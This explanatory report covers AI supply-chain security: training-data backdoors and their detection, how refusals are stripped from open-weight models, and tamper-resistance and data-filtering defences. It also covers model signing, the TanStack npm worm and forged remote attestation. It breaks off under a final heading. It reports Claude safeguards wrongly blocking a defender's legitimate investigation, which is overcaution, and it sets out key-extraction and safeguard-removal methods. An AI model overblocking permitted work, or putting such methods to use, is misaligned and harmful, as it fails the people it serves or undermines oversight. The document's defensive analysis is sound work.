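An attacker may be able to alter a model through its training data, without access to the finished model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result doesn't show that more harmful behaviour is equally easy to plant.

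Some published detection results are encouraging, but they come from models that researchers had altered themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. Four teams and one model are too few to support a general detection rate, but the result suggests that a closed model's customers would find a hidden objective harder to detect than its maker would.

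Detection can work very well when the trigger is present. In 2024, another Anthropic team trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. That could help a company monitor a model in use, but someone inspecting a downloaded file doesn't know which trigger to try. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers addressed this with a scanner that tries to extract parts of a model's poisoned training data and tests them as possible triggers. It needs access to the weights and works best when the backdoor always produces the same output.

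Even a fairly accurate scanner would produce many false alarms on a large collection of models. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, a scan of 3.27 million repositories would produce about 33,000 false alarms. Researchers would have to investigate each one without knowing what behaviour to look for.

Attackers can get a similar effect more easily with a chat template, which can be written to activate on a trigger phrase without retraining the model. Düzgün cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested this on 18 models and four runtimes. Malicious templates are easier to defend against because they are short programs that a person can read.

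## Do a model's safety limits survive once others hold its weights?

A model's safety limits mostly do not survive once others hold its weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the vendor's safety classifier and can fine-tune away the refusals it learned in training. Researchers have had little success so far in making refusals harder to remove. They have had better results from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, though the main experiment used fairly small models.

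### LLaMA and miqu

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running the model but gave the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, which users download from each other's computers, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request, and GitHub acted against a script that downloaded the model, but the torrent had no single host that Meta could ask to delete the files.

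Developers built on LLaMA within weeks. Researchers at Stanford published Alpaca, a cheap method for turning a small version of LLaMA into an assistant comparable to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on ordinary laptops, and the same project later introduced the GGUF format. The Stanford researchers may well have had Meta's permission to use the weights, but after the leak, people without permission could use the method too.

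LLaMA is a poor test of whether safety limits survive because it had none. Meta had trained it to continue text, not to refuse requests. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, including chat versions with safety training, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. It released later Llama models similarly until April 2025. A year later, it replaced Llama in its chatbots with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not release.

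In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. People noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The customer had a watermarked, quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. A watermark can help a company trace a leak but not recover the files. Mensch did not demand their removal, but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

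Hobbyists converted miqu into a format better suited to further training, although this could not restore the lost precision. They also merged copies of it into larger models. The next month, Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It has since released some models openly and kept others closed.

### Why refusals come off so easily

Someone who runs a model without the vendor's classifier also escapes the vendor's monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system that Claude runs on. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told CBS that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for an open-weight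 model. This is true of classifiers and monitoring, but refusals learned in training come with the weights, so the holder has to remove them to avoid them.

Safety limits are easy to remove because of how models learn. A model first learns facts and skills from an enormous amount of text, in a long stage called pretraining. Safety training comes later, is much shorter, and mostly teaches the model which requests to refuse. A model needs much of the same biology to help a student revise for an exam on viruses as to answer a question it should refuse, so teaching it to refuse doesn't erase the biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes safety fine-tuning as often acting like a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place. An attacker who removes the safety training therefore doesn't have to teach the model anything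 new.

Removing a model's safety limits takes little effort once others hold its weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a few harmful training examples were enough to suppress refusals. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals by accident. Another method, abliteration, alters a model's internals so that it stops refusing. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. Many are probably versions of the same few originals, but people who want an unrestricted model can usually download one instead of making it, if they accept the risk of malware.

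### Training a model to resist tampering

One of the best-known attempts to make refusals last is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. During safety training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy does less harm. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over attacks *a* of H(*a*(θ)) + λ · D(θ)

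Here *a*(θ) is the model after attack *a*, H measures how harmful a model is, D measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost before any attack, and λ sets how much the developer cares about that ability. Ordinary safety training reduces only H(θ), the harm from the model as released. The method's weakness is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and only briefly, while a real attacker can choose a different one and train for longer.

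TamperBench tests TAR and similar defences more severely. Its main test covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a defence built in. The researchers attacked each model in nine ways, including training on harmful examples, training on harmless ones, and interfering with the model's internal activity while it ran. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the most damaging one.

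An automatic grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacked models scored as very harmful even though they had lost most of their abilities.

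Every model failed. The worst attack took all 21 above 0.74, and Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, went from 0.64 before any attack to 0.90. Three of the versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct compare as follows:

| Version | Harm score after the worst attack | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
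| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR lowered the harm score, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before any attack. Random guessing would score about 10%. Eight of the 27 points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A model this weak would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

The defences' inventors made those defended versions. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the inventors' recommended settings. TAR reduced the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to the level of random guessing, yet the average harm score after an attack was still at least 0.70. The remaining four defences made almost no difference on the two models with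 safety or chat training.

The defences look better against an attacker who does little training. The researchers also tried a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps (updates to the weights) and only 2% harmful data. Once they tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, the harm score after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the same attack at full strength, no setting of Booster or TAR brought the score below 0.82.

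This may explain why researchers' claims about their own defences have held up badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, several of them about training and evaluation. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of that review, write that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences last several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

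TamperBench's grader scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, not on whether they would work, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help someone do serious harm. Most of the models tested are also small by current standards. But larger size doesn't seem to protect a model, since two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 after training on just 64 harmful examples.

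### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the training data is meant to leave no dangerous knowledge in the model for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to weapons. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to accompany more dangerous knowledge.

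The filter first checked each training document against a list of technical terms, which an AI model had drawn up from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and flagged any that contained at least two of them. A strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the original.

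The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it scored just over 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gets 25%. Always picking the longest answer gets 46%, so that score is weak evidence of knowledge. They therefore removed the questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

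The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the filtered models still had far less of it than the unfiltered one. They estimated that this was more than ten times the fine-tuning that the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous material. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which made no difference to the filtered models. The filtered models did worse than circuit breaking in one tampering test, which used multiple-choice questions and an attack that altered the model's internal activity.

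Ten thousand training steps isn't a high barrier in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. The team thinks the real obstacle is finding good training material, because the makers of the WMDP tests and datasets reported spending over $200,000 on them. That is plausible, but the protection then depends on how scarce the material is, and the team says it doesn't know how much an attacker would need.

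The experiment may also overstate how well the filter works. The researchers drew up its list of terms from the same documents they used in the attack, so the filter targeted exactly the knowledge they later tried to restore. In practice, a developer would have to guess what knowledge attackers will want.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned in training. When the researchers' prompts included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An agent with web search could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using these passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger when it only repeats what its user could have looked up. Even so, a model could help a beginner understand and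 combine what it finds.

The kind of harm the developer wants to prevent also matters. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If so, filtering could keep a model ignorant about pathogens but could not stop it from writing a fraudulent email. Hacking is probably hard to prevent this way too, because much of the knowledge it requires is ordinary programming.

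Work since then has mostly tried to make filtering more precise. *Deep Ignorance* discards whole documents, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. This method should cope better with mislabelled documents, which are a serious problem in a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents. Most leading companies already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities*. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

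*Deep Ignorance* tested a model's knowledge, while TamperBench tested whether a model will comply and did not include any filtered models. The filtering results are therefore not directly comparable with TamperBench's, although they look much better.

### What a leaked closed model would add

The harm from leaked weights depends partly on what people can already download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its index combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

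"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, since an open model can meet it while scoring slightly lower. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their makers can't prepare for, and companies don't always release their best closed models. Its previous estimate of the lag, in October 2025, was three months. For cyber capabilities, which matter more here than most, Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Interconnects adds that the index tests models in simple set-ups, without the harnesses that many of them were trained to use.

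Someone who stole a newly released closed model would therefore be perhaps four to seven months ahead of people who waited for an equally good open model. That would be a modest gain for most criminals, especially since they would need expensive hardware to run the stolen model.

A thief would gain more if the company had not yet released the model, as with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was still testing when its draft announcement leaked. A theft would also matter more if the newest closed models had just become capable of something dangerous that no open model could do. Defenders would lose months they could have used to fix software or prepare in other ways before open models caught up.

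A leaked closed model might also have weaker built-in protection than an open one. Its maker can rely on classifiers and monitoring, which run on the company's servers and would not leak with the weights. A developer who plans to publish the weights knows in advance that protection will depend on training alone and can filter the training data accordingly, though it is unclear how many do.

### The dispute over open weights

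In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 prompted an open letter against restrictions, published on 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land counted 77 organisations four days later. There were more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's full text.

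The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix problems in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also admit that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software and would profit from free models, but Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, also signed.

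The best practical example on the signatories' side came from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month. CBS News reports that Hugging Face tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees the incident as evidence against a "walled garden" approach, since the attack did not involve open weights.

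The episode shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way at a bad moment, but not that public weights are the only solution. Anthropic already offers qualified security practitioners a version of Claude suited to their work, which Hacktron's researchers used to get into OpenAI. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for special access, which a downloaded model doesn't require.

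Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He opposed banning US companies from using Chinese models, partly because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the people he worries about. But he doubted that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he wrote that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

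The Next Web sees some inconsistency in Anthropic's position. In June, the company switched off two of its models worldwide because of a US export-control order, and it objected that other models offered the same capability. The letter's supporters similarly argue that restrictions take a capability away only from people who obey them. The comparison is fair for bans, but Amodei proposed testing before release, which could still prevent a dangerous capability from becoming downloadable for the first time.

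The signatories also want evaluation and protections based on demonstrated harms, so the two sides are closer than the argument in the press suggested. They would still have to agree on what to test. A model that refuses every dangerous request at release can answer them after a cheap modification, so a test of an open-weight model needs to include copies that the testers have fine-tuned to remove its refusals. Those copies should probably also have web search, since it gave the filtered models the information missing from their training data.

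## How can a user check that an AI component has not been altered?

Anyone can modify an open-weight model and upload the result. To check that a downloaded file is the maker's original, users can compare hashes, verify signatures and read provenance records. These checks are good at catching changes made after the maker has built and signed the file, but weak against an attacker who interferes earlier. In 2026 attackers twice released malicious packages with valid provenance records. When a model runs on someone else's machine, the user has no file to check and has to rely on a report signed by the machine's processor. Researchers have forged such reports with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

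### Hashes, signatures and whose key to trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. One common function, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Suppose that a settings file contains a single character, 1 if a safety filter is on and 0 if it is off:

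| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| `1` | `6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b` |
| `0` | `5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9` |

The two hashes look unrelated, even though the files differ by only one character. A user who downloads a model of several hundred gigabytes can therefore check it by computing its hash and comparing the 64 characters with those the maker published.

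The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature avoids this problem. The maker creates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It then computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can make a new signature for a changed file.

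The user still needs to know which public key belongs to the maker. A company can give its customers the key directly, or an organisation they already trust can issue a certificate, which is a signed statement linking a key to a name. Sigstore, a free open-source signing service, ties signatures to online accounts instead. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a new key and expires within minutes. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model includes the signer identity the user expects and the provider that confirms it.

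An account name is easier to recognise than a long key, but the user still has to know the right one. The criminals who imitated an OpenAI model on Hugging Face in May 2026 could have signed their copy with their own account. The signature would have been valid, and only a user who knew which account OpenAI signs with would have noticed that this was a different one.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The log gives the time of signing, so a user can confirm that the short-lived certificate was valid then. The maker can also search the log for signatures in its name that it did not make, but this helps only if the maker does so. A thief who copies an ordinary long-term key, as OpenAI feared in May 2026, can sign files without leaving an entry in any log.

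Verifying a model's signature confirms that the model is what its creators signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes this as confirming that the model is exactly what they intended, but a company can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

### Signing a model made of many files

A model's signature has to cover every file in its folder, including small ones such as the chat template. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format for such folders. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a list of all the files, each with its hash.

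For a hypothetical model with four files, the signing program starts by listing them and computing their hashes. The list might look like this, with invented hashes cut to six characters:

```
weights-1.safetensors    a41f09
weights-2.safetensors    77c3de
config.json              0b92e5
chat_template.jinja      e86d14
```

The program then signs the whole list of hashes and saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged. The user downloads the model and this file, then runs the verification command with the maker's expected identity. The command checks the signature, computes the hashes of the downloaded model files and compares them with those on the list.

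If an attacker edits the chat template, its hash no longer matches `e86d14`. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the list, the maker's signature is no longer valid for the list. The attacker can sign the new list with another account, but then the signer's identity doesn't match the maker's. Because the signature covers all the files together, the attacker also can't combine the weights from one genuine release with the template from another undetected.

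The attacker still has two simpler options: deleting the signature, which works if the user doesn't require one, or presenting an old, genuine release with a known flaw as the latest. The old release's signature is still valid, so the user also has to check the version.

The format works with Sigstore, ordinary keys or a company's own certificates, so a company doesn't have to change how it manages keys to use it. HiddenLayer wrote that two large collections of models, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, were "actively adopting" the format, which could mean anything from a trial to a signature on every model. The people who introduced the format worked for HiddenLayer, NVIDIA and Google, so this is not evidence of wide interest beyond its designers.

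Work on the format has continued. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The paper's goal is tamper-proof records of information about models. In July 2026, OpenSSF (2026) described OMS as covering datasets and agent workflows as well as models.

A signature gives less assurance when the user does not know the model's publisher. The account that hid a trojan in two models in November 2026 could have signed every version it uploaded. The signatures would have proved that the files came from that account, which users had no reason to trust.

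### Provenance records and short-lived credentials

A signature identifies who released a file but not how they made it. An attacker could break into a maker's build system and add malicious code, and the maker could then sign the result without noticing. A provenance record is meant to make this harder by linking a package to the source code and build process behind it. The build service creates the record, which includes the package's hash, the source repository and the workflow (the list of automated steps) that ran. The SLSA project publishes a widely used standard for these records.

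An npm maintainer's publishing token could once stay valid for years. After a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in 2025, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that maintainers would have to log in with a second factor, use tokens that expire after seven days, or use a method called trusted publishing. GitHub also advised them to choose trusted publishing over tokens, as Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding The Github Recommendations For Npm Maintainers* (2026) explains.

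In trusted publishing, the maintainer authorizes one GitHub workflow on npm to publish a package. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub can give it a short-lived identity token, which npm exchanges for permission to publish. This leaves no long-lived publishing token on the maintainer's laptop for a thief to steal.

### How malicious packages got valid records

TanStack, whose packages carried the worm that later reached Mistral's libraries, used trusted publishing. The attackers did not steal an npm token from anyone. They got TanStack's own build system to run their code, as TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes:

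| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 23:29 | The attacker prepares malicious code in a personal copy of TanStack's repository, under the false name "claude" |
| 11 May, 10:49 | The attacker proposes a change to TanStack, titled "WIP: simplify history build" |
| 11:11 | A TanStack workflow runs the malicious code while measuring the change's effect on package size |
| 11:29 | The workflow saves 1.1 GB of files, now including the attacker's, in a shared cache |
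| 11:31 | The attacker empties the proposal and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts someone else's harmless fix, which starts the release workflow |
| 19:20 and 19:26 | Malicious packages appear on npm in two batches |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports them |

GitHub normally requires a maintainer's approval before running tests on a newcomer's pull request. The workflow that measured package size used a setting, `pull_request_target`, that skips this approval. Its author recognized some of the danger and tried to give the job read-only permissions. But GitHub saves the cache with a different credential, which those permissions don't restrict.

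The cache stores downloaded packages so later builds don't have to fetch them again. TanStack's release workflow used the same cache, so eight hours later it loaded the attacker's files and ran them. The malicious code searched the memory of the program running the workflow, found the short-lived identity token and used it to upload the packages directly to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the attacker's code had broken the tests that came before it.

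The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in this way. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces one of the provenance records, which lists TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and a machine run by GitHub. Every entry is true, and a user who compared this record with that of a genuine package would have found the same repository, branch and workflow.

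A provenance record proves where a file was built, but it doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the build. In this case, the record correctly showed that the signature request came from inside a real run of TanStack's release workflow, but the attacker's code had made that request.

### What stronger records would have stopped

Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, writes that the packages had valid records at SLSA's Build Level 3. The same claim appears in several other reports, but SLSA (2026) disputes it. It classes npm's built-in records as Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another build uses, and no build can reach the key that signs the records.

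SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but it seems to be right on this point, since TanStack's build plainly lacked both protections. A service that met Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. But not every project can easily reach Level 3. On GitHub, developers currently have to hand the build to someone else's shared workflow and trust whoever controls it.

Isolation would not have prevented a similar attack two months later on AsyncAPI, another open-source project that publishes through npm. Microsoft (2026) reports that a workflow with the same risky setting exposed the access token of the project's bot account. The attackers used the token to add their own code to branches that publish automatically. AsyncAPI's normal release process then correctly built the unauthorised code and published it with valid records.

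To catch an alteration to a component's source code, a user would need a record of how each change got into it. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added a standard for such records. A company could use these records to reject any package whose source had not been reviewed. Few companies can check the records of every package they depend on, so SLSA suggests that a trusted checker do it and publish a signed summary.

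An independent party can also rebuild the package from the public source and compare the result with the published version. This would have exposed TanStack's malicious packages, because the malicious file came from the cache and was not in the source. It would not have exposed AsyncAPI's, because the rebuilt package would also contain the attackers' code. Rebuilding model weights is rarely practical, because it would mean repeating the training.

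The TanStack packages also had warning signs unrelated to their records. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/\* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) notes that the main malicious file, at 2.3 MB, was missing from each package's list of expected files. Kurmi compared one package with its clean predecessor and found that it had grown from 101 files to 124, and from 0.9 MB to 3.2 MB unpacked. Both runs of the release workflow had also failed, yet new packages had appeared on npm. SLSA says an alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded.

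TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders. In its postmortem, TanStack credits different researchers in different places and says they found the packages within 20 minutes, but the timeline puts the first report half an hour after the first batch. Removing the packages took longer. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff. TanStack says it was lucky that the attacker broke the tests, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

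TanStack learned that trusted publishing has no review of individual releases. It is considering a return to short-lived tokens with a manual check, or a way to detect releases that come from an unexpected step in the workflow. Detecting such releases seems better. According to Kurmi, the worm spread by finding and using npm tokens that could publish without a second factor, so a project that went back to tokens would have to use ones that require it.

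### Checking a model on someone else's machine

Hashes and signatures don't help a customer who sends prompts to a model on a cloud company's server. The operator could swap the model for a cheaper one, change the system prompt or record the conversations. Remote attestation is supposed to let the customer detect changes to the server's software.

The check depends on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area that the rest of the computer can't normally read or change. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. A cloud company can therefore run a server without being able to see what the customer computes on it. Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating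 system. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP.

When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software it loads. The customer sends a random number and asks for a report. The processor puts the measurement and the random number in the report and signs it with a key that a certificate from Intel or AMD links to a genuine chip. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

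The customer then checks the signature, the random number and the version of the chip's firmware, and compares the measurement with the expected one. To work out the expected measurement, the customer needs a copy of the software that is supposed to be running. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version, lists a free program that computes it. If all the checks pass, the customer can send prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. A company can also use the result to decide whether to release the key to encrypted weights.

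For a large model, the customer needs a second report because most of the work runs on a graphics processor. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest properties of large generative models, uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The H100 reports measurements of its own firmware and configuration, and the protected machine has to check that report before relying on the card.

The measurement covers the software the machine starts with. If the program loads the weights later, the report doesn't cover them unless the program also hashes them and includes the hash in the report. A complete report identifies which model is running but doesn't rule out hidden behaviour in its weights.

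### Attacks on the processor's report

Remote attestation fails if someone extracts the key that signs the reports. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its socket and lets an attacker read the data passing through. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the server's operator already has.

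Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt the data on the wires deterministically, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise a value that appears again.

This is enough to recover a signing key. For each signature, the processor picks a secret one-time number *k*, works through it a few bits at a time and looks up each group of bits in a table. With a table of 16 entries, each lookup depends on four bits of *k*. The researchers made a dictionary of how the entries look when encrypted, then matched the value the processor was using against it to learn those bits. The finished signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

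s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can rearrange this to get the key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The researchers extracted the key from an Intel machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date by watching it produce a single signature, and could then sign any report they liked. They could also present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, they ran the front end of a language model without any protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, even with a feature enabled that AMD had added to stop similar software attacks.

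Two other attacks published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used an interposer, but SecurityWeek reports that they worked only on older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM points several memory addresses to the same physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on having organisations vouch for particular machines. *TEE Anchor* traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption, which it says only new hardware can fix. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, so the same data looked different each time. Chuang and colleagues write that the move to deterministic encryption was meant to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A large language model could not fit in 512 MB.

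The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD has no plans to address the TEE.fail attack because it considers physical attacks out of scope, and that Intel takes the same view. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the encryption on current chips with an update. As of October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings and mainly worries about other customers or remote intruders. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants attestation because they don't trust the operator, who can open the server. Several of the services that Chuang and colleagues broke belong to blockchain networks, some of which let anyone join with a machine at home.

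Some of those networks have started to check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. This makes a home-made interposer much harder to use. But the customer then has to trust whoever runs the data centre or keeps the list, and attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Guards and locked doors don't stop an attack that runs entirely in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which date from 2021. The attack combines two flaws. One is in how the chip decrypts its firmware, and it lets the attacker run code on the chip's security processor. The other is in the part that controls access to the chip's permanently stored secrets. Together they expose the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. As the paper's title suggests, the chip could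 then appear to have the latest updates when it does not. A customer can reduce this risk by refusing reports from Milan processors.

| Check | Alteration it detects | Alteration it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted source | Any change after the maker computed the hash | Changes made before that |
| Digital signature | A change by anyone without the private key | Changes by someone who stole the key, or made before the maker signed |
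| Public log of signatures | Files signed in the maker's name without its knowledge, if the maker watches the log | Malicious files that the maker signed itself |
| OMS model signature | A changed or swapped file in the model's folder | Hidden behaviour in the signed weights; an old release offered as new |
| Provenance record | A package built from another repository or workflow | Malicious code inside the expected build, as at TanStack |
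| Record of source changes | Code added without the required review | Malicious code that a reviewer approved |
| Independent rebuild | A package that doesn't match its source | Malicious code in the source, as at AsyncAPI |
| Remote attestation | Different software from what the customer expects | Anything behind a report forged with an extracted key; weights that the measured software doesn't hash |

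## How can a company keep its development kit from getting out?

A company can easily prevent a leak like Claude Code's by comparing the finished package with a list of the files it intends to release. Stopping intruders and employees from taking the kit is more work, because the company has to restrict who can open its code and models and how much data can leave its network. It can't fully protect the parts it installs on customers' machines, but it can make them harder to copy and mark them so that it can trace a leak.

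### Checking the package before release

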